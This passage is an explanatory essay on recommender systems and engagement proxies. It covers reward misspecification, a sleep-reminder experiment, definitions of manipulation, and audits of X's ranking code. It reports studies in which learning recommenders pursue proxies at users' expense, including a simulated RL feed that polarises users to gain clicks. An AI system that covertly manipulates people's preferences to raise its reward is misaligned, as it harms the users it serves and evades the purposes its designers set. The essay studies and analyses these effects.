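This need not be harmful, because the gains in the proxy could be worth more than the losses. The second theorem gives the condition under which the losses eventually outweigh the gains. For any level of utility, the set of possible states that reach at least that level must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. If this holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising the proxy eventually reduces people's utility to or below any given level, however low. If the compactness condition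 doesn't hold, this guarantee of harm fails for at least some proxies.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system. The four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Suppose the system starts with a chronological feed that is strong on diversity and well-being, and that no attribute can fall below zero:

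| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy rises throughout. Total utility also rises at first, so an early study would correctly find that the new system had made people better off. Beyond the midpoint, pursuing the same objective makes them worse off. The last step raises the proxy by 0.14 and eliminates the remaining 2 points of diversity and well-being.

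In the example, total utility never drops below 14.14 because no attribute can fall below zero. The theorem's unlimited losses require an omitted attribute that can keep falling and, as it does, keep freeing resources for the others.

Other assumptions limit how far the theorem applies to real platforms. The goods must compete for a shared resource, such as attention or screen space. When a platform has room to improve on everything, as Expedia apparently did, a better ranking can raise the proxy without reducing the other goods. The model also assumes that the objective never changes and that the system optimizes it as far as possible, whereas companies revise their formulas and stop projects. So the theorem is better read as a warning about leaving an incomplete objective in place for a long time than as a prediction for any particular feed.

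Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a system can prevent the loss by holding every omitted attribute constant, since any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain. A guardrail with no tolerance is meant to do this, but it can protect only attributes that somebody measures.

The other way is to keep changing the proxy so that it covers whichever attributes would add the most utility for the resources they use. At the start of the example, these are revenue and engagement quality, so the designers chose well. At the midpoint, a little more of the same resources would add equal utility in any of the four attributes, and the designers should stop. This method works only if the system never wastes resources and moves slowly enough for people to react. An auditor could ask when a company last reviewed its objective, and whether anyone has compared the current levels of the attributes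 it omits with their levels at the start.

An objective can also be flawed because it rewards something it shouldn't. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a system that can reach a goal worth a large reward, *M*, or stay at a stepping stone on the way. Reaching the goal sends the system back to an ordinary state for a long time, so even pursuing the goal well earns a low reward per step. If the designer rewards being at the stepping stone with one twentieth of *M*, the system earns more by staying there forever. Similarly, if a feed were rewarded for the time people spend looking for something good to watch, it could score well by keeping them from finding it.

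### Behaviour that misstates what people want

The problems so far have come from goods that the company fails to measure or include. But even a platform that aims only to make users happy can fail if it infers their wishes from their behaviour. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest eats them all, when the guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away.

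The model divides each user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. After each item, System 1 wants another with probability *p*, which the paper calls the "moreishness" of the content. If it does, the user continues without thinking. Otherwise, System 2 decides whether to leave. After each item, System 2 still wants more with a separate probability *q*, until it has had enough.

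A session thus has two phases. While System 2 is interested, the user gets an average value *v* from each item and gives up *W*, the value of doing something else. This phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. Afterwards, the user gets nothing from the content but stays for as long as System 1 keeps reaching for the next item, which adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. Adding the phases together gives:

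expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Moreishness makes sessions longer and users worse off, whereas lasting interest makes sessions longer and users better off. With *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, three feeds compare as follows:

| | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Utility per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
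| Feed with more lasting interest | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Feed with more moreish content | 0.80 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |

An A/B test of average session length would show a 60 percent increase for both new feeds, although one raises utility by 60 percent and the other cuts it by 60 percent.

If the platform keeps making its content more moreish, sessions grow to ten items, where the user's utility is zero. Beyond that, the user, deciding with System 2, expects a visit to do more harm than good and quits altogether. The platform therefore sees sessions lengthen steadily until users suddenly leave. When only moreishness varies, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with no net benefit.

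Some moreish content can raise both engagement and utility if it is also more enjoyable. Engagement can also mislead even when users don't act impulsively. A series of instructional videos may keep someone watching longer than one short video that answers the question, yet be worth less to them. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the content that maximises engagement differs from the content that maximises utility, the content that maximises engagement must be either more moreish, or longer-lasting in its appeal but less valuable per item. If none of the content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement gives users nearly the best result possible.

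The paper suggests several checks, but they don't all detect the same thing. One is to ask people after a session how worthwhile it was and see whether they rate longer sessions higher. In the model, if *p* is greater than *q*, satisfaction eventually declines as sessions get longer. But the moreish feed in the table would pass this check, because its *q* is slightly higher than its *p*. People would rate longer sessions slightly higher than short ones, even though the average session is worth less than half as much as on the original feed. The company would learn more by asking the same question in both groups of an A/B test.

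A platform could also ask people how much time they want to spend and compare the answer with how much they spend. Users of the moreish feed want five items and consume eight. This gap measures moreishness directly, but a platform shouldn't just try to minimise it, because people who never visit don't overconsume either.

The model makes the strong assumptions that items don't change during a session, that users know how much good or harm to expect from a visit, and that the content doesn't alter their tastes, as it might on some platforms. More debatably, it assumes that the reflective self is right. Someone who says they would rather watch less may be reporting what they think they ought to want. But without some such standard, it is unclear what it means to say that a user watched too much.

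### A remedy that became training data

A platform could act on the model by inserting reminders to take a break, which Kleinberg and colleagues treat as items with low value and low moreishness. Mixing them into a very moreish feed might significantly shorten sessions and leave users better off. But the model holds the content fixed, whereas a real recommender system learns from how people respond to a reminder.

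This seems to have happened on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign there to reduce late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos, mostly under 30 seconds, telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. From April 29 to May 6, 2022, the platform randomly assigned 10 percent of its users to the campaign and left the rest on the ordinary feed.

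Between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., the system added a small bonus to the score of any reminder video for users in the campaign. The bonus made the video more likely to appear but didn't guarantee it, and the system stopped adding the bonus once the user had received one reminder. At most, the campaign changed about one in 400 of the videos a typical user gets in a day.

The researchers followed 200,000 users, half in the campaign group and half in the control group. The campaign succeeded in reaching more users, with 18.5 percent of the campaign group receiving a reminder, compared with 2.3 percent of the control group. But late-night use was 14.75 percent higher in the campaign group, and overall use was 2.18 percent higher. These averages include the many users who never saw a reminder. For those who saw one because of the campaign, the estimated increase in late-night use was 93 percent.

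Overall use stayed about 0.8 to 1 percent higher for six weeks after the campaign, and then the difference was no longer distinguishable from zero. Late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher in the eighth week, the last one studied.

Luo and colleagues explain this as "forced exploration". Before the campaign, they argue, the system underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. It seldom showed those users any, so it collected little evidence that could correct the mistake. The reminders provided that evidence by getting people to watch the celebrities. The system then updated its estimates of their tastes and kept recommending related videos after the bonus ended.

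Several findings fit this account. Users who never opened the app between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. didn't change their behaviour, and no one watched more live streams, which the bonus didn't affect. The mix of recommended videos changed, and the change lasted. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of gaming videos was 3.9 percent higher than in the control group and the share of videos about books was 2.4 percent lower. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the experiment tended to gain the most. If the reminders had only been a novelty, the effect should have faded quickly and been mostly limited to celebrity videos.

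Other findings fit less well. Celebrity entertainment itself gained only 0.6 percent in those eight weeks, far less than games. The researchers expected the largest changes among users who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates point that way, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

The reminders may also have worked as advertising. Luo and colleagues tested this by measuring how often people watched the videos the system recommended. That rate rose across almost all categories, with no clear link to celebrity content, which is evidence against an advertising effect tied to celebrities. They can't rule out that the campaign made people fonder of the app in general. They also didn't observe the system's updates directly, so the evidence that the campaign increased use is stronger than the evidence for why it did.

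If the account is right, the comparison probably understates the effect. Both groups used the same recommender system, so what it learned from the campaign group may also have changed the control group's recommendations. A platform that counted only delivered reminders would have missed the increase in late-night use. The company could detect the increase only by keeping a control group and following both groups after the campaign ended.

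Luo and colleagues measured only behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show whether the increase harmed anyone. They call the implications for users' welfare "an open question". People may have enjoyed the extra hours because the videos suited them better, or they may have been tired the next day and wished they had gone to bed. Usage logs can't distinguish these cases, and the study did not survey users about their sleep.

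## How hidden trade-offs differ from manipulative design

The platform that sent the sleep reminders was trying to reduce late-night use but increased it. Nobody there set out to manipulate users. Whether the recommender system manipulated them anyway depends on what counts as manipulation, which researchers disagree about.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines how an AI system could manipulate people without its designers intending it. It identifies four elements that earlier definitions combine in different ways.

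A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward during training. A recommender system rewarded for viewing time may have an incentive to steer people into a long video series, because many will keep watching just to avoid wasting the hours they have already spent. A system with this incentive won't necessarily act on it, since it may have too little data or training to discover the tactic. A system has more room to change a person if it plans over hundreds of recommendations, since no single recommendation can make someone addicted.

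Intent distinguishes a reliable pattern from an accident. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects its objective, without taking a position on whether it has a mind. The usual tests for intent require knowing what effects the system predicts its actions will have, and many systems store no such predictions in a readable form.

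Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. On this account, influence that people know about is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. It is less clear what people must be unaware of for the influence to count as covert. Most users know that software ranks their feed, but few know what it is optimized for or how the company trained it.

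Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues cite, an action harms a person if they would have been better off on balance without it. Some influence that looks manipulative may therefore be beneficial. For example, making organ donation the default on a form works largely because people don't bother to change it. If a feed shifts people's politics to the left or right, they will disagree about whether it has harmed them.

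The sleep reminders show that some of these elements can be present without the others. If the explanation by Luo and colleagues is right, the system corrected a mistaken estimate of what people already liked. It had an incentive to do so, and users couldn't see it happening, but it did not need to change anyone's tastes. It is hard to verify that this is what happened. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) points out that when a system keeps learning, people can't easily tell whether it has learned about its users, whether the users have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score.

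A hidden trade-off can occur without any of this influence. For a little more engagement, a company might reject a feed that would satisfy users far more. The choice is covert in one sense, because users don't know about the better option, and they may be worse off than they could have been. But the company hasn't tried to change how they think, and their tastes and judgement may be the same as before.

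### Interfaces, learned influence and weights

Designers build deceptive interfaces by hand to exploit known weaknesses in people's thinking. Common examples are subscriptions that take one click to start and many to cancel, and advertisements for bargains that turn out not to be available. In November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to address such designs. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would prohibit interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" and list designs that are unfair in all circumstances. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reports that the law would ban false claims that a product is almost sold out, among other tricks. Such a claim deceives shoppers regardless of how the site ranks its products.

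Learned influence arises in training, when a system gets more reward by changing people, rather than from a designer's intent to manipulate them. It may not be visible on the screen.

A weighting that favours engagement is simpler than either a manipulative interface or a system that learns to change its users. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) reproduces a simplified scoring formula by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray that adds 10 times the probability of a share and subtracts 10 times the probability that a post is clickbait. A post's score stays the same if both probabilities rise by one percentage point. If the company halves the clickbait penalty to 5, half a point of extra share probability makes up for one point of clickbait probability. More clickbait will then reach the top of the feed, although the interface is the same and the system has learned nothing new about its users.

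### User tampering step by step

The most detailed account of learned influence concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over a series of steps. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) analyses a media feed of this kind with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects.

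The diagram starts with the state, the record of recent recommendations and clicks that the system can observe at each step. The system recommends an item, the user clicks or doesn't, and the state changes. The system then receives a reward that depends on the new state.

However, the record doesn't show why people click. Suppose Alice and Bob have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a variable for the user's actual interests, which the system can't observe. One arrow runs from interests to later clicks, and another runs from recommendations to interests, since what people read can change what they care about.

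Two kinds of path now lead from a recommendation to a reward:

- recommendation → clicks → reward
- recommendation → interests → later clicks → reward

Designers want the system to use the first path. The second gives it what Kasirzadeh and Evans call an instrumental control incentive, meaning it can affect its reward through the user's interests. User tampering is "learnable" if some change in those interests would also raise the system's expected reward. The system "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

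Removing the second path is difficult because the system must observe clicks to learn, and clicks depend on interests. Designers could instead reward it for the clicks predicted by an earlier model of the user's preferences. But then someone who became interested in politics through friends would keep getting a feed suited to their old interests.

To see whether a system would exploit such an opportunity, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed that recommends 30 articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance for each of the other two kinds. The other four users are moderately left, centrist, moderately right and strongly right. Showing partisan users an article from the opposing side raises their chance of clicking on articles from their own side, to a maximum of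 75 percent.

Tampering can increase total clicks under these rules. If the strong left user's preferences stayed fixed, 30 left-wing articles would bring an average of 12 clicks. If eight of the 30 are right-wing instead, those eight bring an average of only 0.8 clicks, so the other 22 must bring more than 11.2 to beat 12. They will if the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles has risen above about 51 percent.

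The researchers trained the recommender with Q-learning, a method that estimates the total future reward of each action in each state and updates the estimates from experience. For the two left-wing users, the resulting strategy had three phases. In roughly the first quarter of the session, the system tested their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, although few users clicked on them. In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing articles, which the users were now keener on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It mostly showed centrist articles to the centrist user, whom it could not polarise. The same phases appeared with users who were not included in training.

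Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulation, greatly simplifying research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation. The experiment is good evidence that a learning system can find and use such an effect without anyone telling it to, but we can learn little from it about how often real feeds do so.

A much cruder strategy got a similar number of clicks by recommending the first ten articles at random and then sticking with the most successful source. It also polarised people a little by chance, since about a third of its early articles came from the opposing side. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly led to deliberate polarisation when a milder strategy did about as well. A company in this simulated world could therefore avoid most of the tampering with little loss of engagement, but would have no reason to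 if it compared only clicks.

There is less evidence from real platforms. YouTube has used reinforcement learning to choose candidate videos, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that one correction to the method raised watch time by 0.85 percent. The system's design assumes that a recommendation affects what the user will want later. But according to the survey, the original study did not isolate that effect, so the gain could have come just from choosing a better set of videos.

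### Estimating how a feed changes preferences

A company could try to predict such changes before launching a new system. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this using ordinary records of what people saw and chose.

First, they train a model to estimate a user's next preferences from that history. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so they assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices and train the model to match the choices people made. Then they simulate the user's future choices under the new recommender. It offers a list of items, the model predicts which one the user picks, and that pick joins the history for the next round. Repeating this many times gives a range of preferences that users might develop.

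The next problem is deciding which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define a bad change. They name a few "safe" ones and flag whatever departs too far from them. One safe reference point is for preferences to stay as they were at the start. Another is for them to develop as they would under a recommender that picks items at random, which the paper treats as a rough stand-in for having no recommender at all. The distance from a reference point is:

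distance = value of the chosen items under the preferences the feed produces − value of the same items under the safe preferences

The values are averages, summed over all the steps. The distance is large if people end up loving items they wouldn't have cared about before.

The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. They compared a recommender that maximises long-term engagement, one that looks only at the next choice, and a long-term one that also earns reward when its items suit the two sets of safe preferences:

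| Value of the chosen items under | Long-term | Next choice only | Long-term, with safe preferences rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences the feed produces | 7.49 | 5.71 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 1.99 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under a random feed | −1.09 | 2.01 | 4.57 |

The first recommender looks best on engagement, but its items had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences, because it had shifted those preferences towards ones that made users' choices more predictable. The short-sighted recommender shifted preferences in the same direction but by less, so a short time horizon reduces the problem without removing it.

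Staying close to the safe preferences reduces engagement. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, although engagement fell by about 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28. They gave engagement and the two safe references equal weight, but a company that used the method would have to choose its own weights. Preventing manipulation would thus create another trade-off, which the company could disclose or hide.

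The figures in the table rely on the simulated users' true preferences. When the researchers estimated the values from choice records instead, the penalised system still ranked above the unpenalised one, but the estimates were sometimes far off. For the first recommender, the estimate in the bottom row was 2.05 instead of −1.09. An auditor using this method might correctly identify the more worrying of two systems but badly misjudge how far either had changed people. The researchers also designed the simulated users so that a recommender would gain by changing their preferences, and real people's tastes depend on much more than their feed.

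### When people welcome the change

Ashton and Franklin object that these methods ignore what users want to become. Preferences often change for reasons people are glad of, and a recommender that introduces someone to jazz has changed their preferences without wronging them. Comparing the change with a random feed doesn't reveal whether they welcome it. Ashton and Franklin argue that a system also needs to know people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences:

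| | Likes the item | Dislikes the item |
|---|---|---|
| Glad to have this preference | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| Wishes they didn't | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

Someone who enjoys a trashy film but wishes they didn't has a guilty pleasure. People can also wish their tastes would change in the future. For example, someone who dislikes mushrooms might want to like them so they could enjoy more dishes. A system that kept this person away from mushrooms would be acting on a preference they want to lose.

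Some people already try to control how a recommender affects them. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) gives the example of a listener who skips a favourite "guilty pleasure" song for fear of getting too many like it. In the log, the skip would look like dislike. The model in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) includes people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their preferences from drifting. Such users know that the feed influences them, which casts doubt on covertness as a test of manipulation. Ashton and Franklin reject that test because someone can understand how a manipulation works and still be its victim. They distinguish manipulation from self-development mainly by whether the person has given permission.

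A platform could therefore ask for permission. Ashton and Franklin suggest telling people how a recommendation may affect their preferences before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. The platform could also tell people what it thinks they like and let them disagree. But Ashton and Franklin concede that a system might get round this by changing people's meta-preferences first. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they want to spend on an app next month, but many might want to spend less than the company would like.

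### Whether hidden trade-offs are harder to expose

There is an argument that an auditor will find it harder to expose a hidden trade-off than to expose manipulation:

1. An auditor can often recognise manipulation by a feature of the design.
2. A trade-off may lie only in a number.
3. Proving a trade-off requires an alternative ranking and a measure of the good given up.
4. Finding a trade-off does not yet show a wrong, since every platform must weigh goals.

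The premise that manipulative design has recognisable features holds for deceptive interfaces but not for learned manipulation. An inspector can compare an "almost sold out" label with the warehouse records, or time how long it takes to cancel a subscription. But to show that a real feed exploits user tampering in Kasirzadeh and Evans's sense, an auditor would have to know what the system would have learned if recommendations had no effect on preferences, which no one can observe. Even with a randomised experiment, Luo and colleagues could only infer that the system had learned from the reminders. When a feature is visible, an auditor may still learn little about its effect by inspecting it. DSA Observatory's *Policy Brief DFA* (2026) argues that infinite scroll and autoplay steer people's behaviour and goals over time, so rules aimed at individual decisions can't adequately address them.

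Some hidden trade-offs, such as the halved clickbait penalty, are recorded only as a number in the code. Others are even less visible. If a company chooses between two finished rankings at a launch meeting, the code may contain no number that records the choice. When there is a number, the company can publish it, and anyone who reads it can work out how many likes one reply is worth. A learned manipulation strategy can't be published as a number in this way because it is spread across a model's parameters. When Twitter, now X, released parts of its ranking code in 2023, it withheld those parameters, which Carroll, Chan and colleagues consider the most important component for an audit of manipulation. Outsiders could therefore see some of the platform's priorities but not what its models had learned about influencing people.

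To prove a trade-off, an auditor needs both an alternative ranking and a measure to compare it by, as the comparison of rejected launch options showed. A shop's false claim about its stock can be identified without an alternative, but learned manipulation also requires a comparison, and a more demanding one. Any ranking that the company could have launched is enough to prove a trade-off. To prove manipulation, the baseline has to represent the absence of improper influence, and it is unclear whether that means a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's or no feed at all. The company's own A/B tests may already contain the alternative ranking, but no log records how a person would have developed without the improper influence.

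The two problems can also combine. If a feed changes people's tastes, they will rate it by their new tastes, so a survey may find that they have given up nothing. An auditor must first decide whether to measure the trade-off by users' judgement before the change or after it.

Companies can't avoid weighing goals, and many of their reasons for seeking engagement are acceptable. The law firm Freshfields notes that traders generally have a legitimate interest in designing products that increase demand. An auditor who finds that a platform gave up some user satisfaction for engagement therefore needs a further standard, such as a legal duty or the company's own promise, to say that it did wrong. Showing manipulation may not establish wrongdoing either, depending on the definition. By Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, a feed that deliberately cultivated a welcome interest in mathematics would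 be tampering with its users. An auditor can avoid that result by making harm part of the definition, but must then prove harm before calling a design manipulative.

A trade-off can also be wrongful for reasons unrelated to anyone's preferences. The case against Trivago relied on a broken promise and price data, both of which are easier to establish than a change in someone's preferences.

The argument therefore holds for deceptive interfaces but not for manipulation in general. An outsider with only a phone will find a misleading button more easily than a hidden weight or a learned strategy. An auditor with access to the ranking weights and the company's experiments may well be able to measure a trade-off but not to tell whether the system manipulates anyone.

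### Three examples

Infinite scroll loads new posts for as long as a person keeps scrolling. It is in plain sight and involves no false claim, so it isn't deceptive like a fake low-stock warning. *A fair digital future at risk*, by the European digital rights network EDRi, classifies it as addictive design, which exploits psychological triggers, rather than deceptive design, which hides or complicates information. EDRi calls both manipulative. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that the proposed act would blacklist deceptive designs but provide an off switch for addictive features.

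Whether infinite scroll manipulates people depends mainly on whether manipulation has to be covert. Users can see that the feed has no end, but they may not notice how much longer they stay because of it. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the Commission describes addictive design as leading people to spend more time and money than they planned. Because that description concerns people's intentions, a company could test it by giving one group infinite scroll and another a feed that pauses every 20 posts, then asking both how long they had meant to stay. Infinite scroll may make content more "moreish" in the sense of Kleinberg and colleagues, but it also saves people from having to press a button. A company that keeps it is therefore also trading off users' control over their time against convenience and viewing time.

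A feed that changes people's tastes to match what it shows may have no suspicious feature. Suppose a video app gradually shifts people's tastes from long documentaries to short crime clips, because it has more of the clips and can predict reactions to them better. Engagement would rise, and satisfaction scores might too, since people would answer surveys according to their new tastes. Asking people beforehand what they would like to watch more of, and afterwards whether they are glad of the change, would help show whether it was welcome. To attribute the change to the feed, the company would also need to give a randomly chosen group a different feed. If people do welcome their new taste, Ashton and Franklin's objection to manipulation is much weaker, but there may still be a trade-off if another feed would have introduced them to something they valued more.

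A feed can openly favour time spent without manipulating anyone. If the company states that it ranks videos by expected viewing time, and the system matches videos to existing tastes, users can choose the app knowing its goal, though they may still regret how they use it. Brown argues that feeds based on behaviour frustrate people's second-order desires (the desires they endorse on reflection), because a record of what someone watched doesn't show whether they wanted to want it. A feed can frustrate these desires without changing users' preferences.

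Disclosing a goal doesn't settle whom it serves, either. *Agentic AI* (2026) notes that two accounts of YouTube's move from clicks to watch time can both be accurate yet lead to different conclusions about whose interests the new target primarily served. A company may also disclose that it favors viewing time without disclosing, or even measuring, what its users lose as a result.

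## What published code and ranking weights reveal

X has published more of its recommender system than any other major social network has, and has twice published its ranking weights. X left out different things each time, so how much outsiders can learn depends on the release.

### Releases from 2023 to 2026

The company, then called Twitter, first published its code on March 31, 2023. Its owner, Elon Musk, promised that anyone interested would be able to work out "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". The ranking weights weren't in the code. Narayanan explained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that the company adjusts the weights too often to keep them there, so it published them in a separate file, which it soon revised.

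| Release | Main contents | Ranking weights |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Much of the code behind the "For You" feed | Like 0.5, reply 13.5 |
| September 2025 | A major update that added the language model Grok | 30 weights, all zero by default |
| January 2026 | A new codebase with a ranking model based on Grok | None |
| May 2026 | An update with a pipeline that outsiders can run | None |
| August 2026 | A codebase 10 to 15 times larger, with more detail on filters and ranking | Like 0.5, reply 5.0 |

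After the January release, X was supposed to publish new code every four weeks, with notes on the changes, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The blog post *X For You Feed Algorithm* (nisalrenuja, 2026) dates the next major update to May 15. That update still left out the values of the weights, which X loads when the system runs.

X published those values in August. Li and Gao confirm that it had cut the reply weight from 13.5 to 5.0 and given quote posts the same weight as replies. Social Media Today also reports that a reply is worth about 5 points and that copying a post's link is worth about 20, the equivalent of 40 likes. This implies that a like is worth 0.5 points, the same as in 2023.

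Research on X's code can be out of date by the time it appears. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 system and tried the new reply and quote weights in it. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), the most thorough examination of the code, appeared in November, three months after the latest release, but it covers the September 2025 version. Anything it found missing may since have become public.

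### Tracing posts back through the code

Bekavac and Mayer worked backwards through the 2025 codebase, which has about 615,000 lines, rather than reading it from start to finish. They listed the components that X had described as live or new, then found where the code assembles the finished feed. From there, they looked for the code or data that produces each signal affecting a post's place in the feed, and then for whatever produces that. Each search ended either inside the published code or at a dead end, meaning a model, service, list or setting that the running code needs but the release lacks.

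They also checked that each component was reachable, meaning that the code for the current feed calls it. X had added the 2025 system without deleting everything it replaced. In the leftover files, Bekavac and Mayer counted 36 references to settings that the release no longer defines. Some were in filters against posts from "competitor" accounts, and 17 were to the engagement weights of the 2023 ranker. An auditor who skipped this check could have accused X of suppressing its competitors based on abandoned code. But the check covers only the code X published, and its servers may run something different.

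Bekavac and Mayer then sorted the components by how much an outsider can learn about them:

| Class | What the auditor can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The logic and its settings | The rule that drops posts older than 48 hours |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values X uses | The penalty on posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
| III. Interface only | A call to an outside model or service, and what comes back | Grok's labels |
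| IV. Opaque | A name | The list of "evergreen" posts, which can get extra routes into the feed |

To show how the classes mix, they followed a paying user's reply as the system considers it for someone who doesn't follow that user. About 35 sources can supply posts from unfollowed accounts, but X uses settings outside the code to control how many posts each contributes. Anyone can verify that the reply must be less than 48 hours old. Other services then supply the author's verification status and a measure of how well the post matches the viewer's interests. A model called Navi, which is not in the release, predicts 15 kinds of engagement, and the code adds up the weighted predictions. It then multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply. Together, these reductions leave the post with 56 percent of its score, unless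 X has replaced the default values.

The weights in that sum would reveal the most about X's trade-offs, but all 30 are zero by default. With those defaults every post would score zero, so X must load other values when the system runs. The code does limit those values. The weight on a predicted report can't be positive, so predicting that someone will report a post can never raise its score. But 22 of the 30 weights can be anything from −10,000 to 10,000, so a reader can't tell whether X rewards or penalises those actions.

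Five of the other weights are for dwell time, or how long someone pauses on a post. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan had welcomed the apparent absence of such signals from the 2023 formula, because people stare at trashy posts they would never share. The 2025 code includes weights for dwell time, but they are zero in the published version, so nobody outside X could tell whether it had begun to reward dwell time.

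Bekavac and Mayer count the missing weights as one of 13 dead-ends:

| Area | Missing from the 2025 release |
|---|---|
| Ranking | The Navi model; an alternative model called Phoenix; the values of the 30 weights; the switches that turn Grok, Phoenix and other features on or off |
| Users and their interests | The services that match posts to interests; the settings and data behind authors' reputation scores; the source of the verification badges other than the paid one |
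| Grok | The prompts and model that produce its labels; the definitions of the labels; the key to its topic categories |
| Selected content | The process that picks evergreen posts; the process that fills an index of evergreen videos; the product behind a video carousel in the feed |

X has good reasons to withhold some of these. Publishing moderation thresholds, for example, would help spammers stay just below them. But outsiders can't judge from the release alone whether an omission protects users or only the company. For each dead end, the audit therefore lists what a researcher would need to request and which question it would answer.

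X's treatment of paying users shows how a trade-off can become harder to see from one release to the next. When a subscriber with a blue checkmark posted, the 2023 code multiplied the post's score by 4 for the subscriber's followers and by 2 for everyone else. These multipliers don't translate directly into reach, but anyone reading the code could see that X was moving posts from paid accounts above posts that its model expected viewers to engage with more.

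In the 2025 version, those multipliers are gone or remain only in code that no longer runs. The author's paid status is still an input to the ranking model, which may have learned to raise or lower scores because of it. To find out, an auditor would have to score the same posts with the status on and off, but outsiders didn't have the model.

### A language model inside the system

In the 2025 code, Grok, the large language model from Musk's company xAI, attaches 13 pieces of information to each post, including whether it is spam, violent, low-quality or "slop". Four filters can then remove posts based on these labels. An auditor can read the filters, but they do little more than remove the posts Grok has marked. X doesn't define spam or slop in the release, so the standard for removing posts exists only in Grok's prompts and parameters. The labels and filters are off by default, and the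 release doesn't include the settings that would show whether X uses them.

The 2023 release contained training code for an older kind of abuse classifier, with eight named categories. X withheld the trained model, but a researcher with access to it could have run it twice on the same post and got the same answer. A language model may label the same post differently the second time. Grok labels each post once and the system stores the result, so if a post was filtered out in March, Grok might not flag it when run again in June. According to Bekavac and Mayer, releasing Grok's prompts and parameters would help but would not make past decisions reproducible. Auditors would also need the stored labels.

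Published code may not show every use of a label. One of Grok's labels marks a post as politically left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, X uses it "only for metrics tracking", and the audit found no filter or ranking step that uses it. However, if a logging option is on, the system records how many posts of each leaning it served to each user. X's other services could use those counts for advertising or to train another model, and the published code doesn't show whether they do.

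In 2026, X also began ranking posts with a model based on Grok. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) describes it as a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, adapted for recommendation. It still predicts how likely each user is to like, reply to or share a post, and X still adds up the weighted predictions. But X dropped the signals that engineers had designed for the older model, and the new one learns what matters from users' past behaviour instead. Auditors therefore have less to read. In 2023, for instance, an outsider could see that an author's reputation score went into the ranking.

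### The dispute over partial releases

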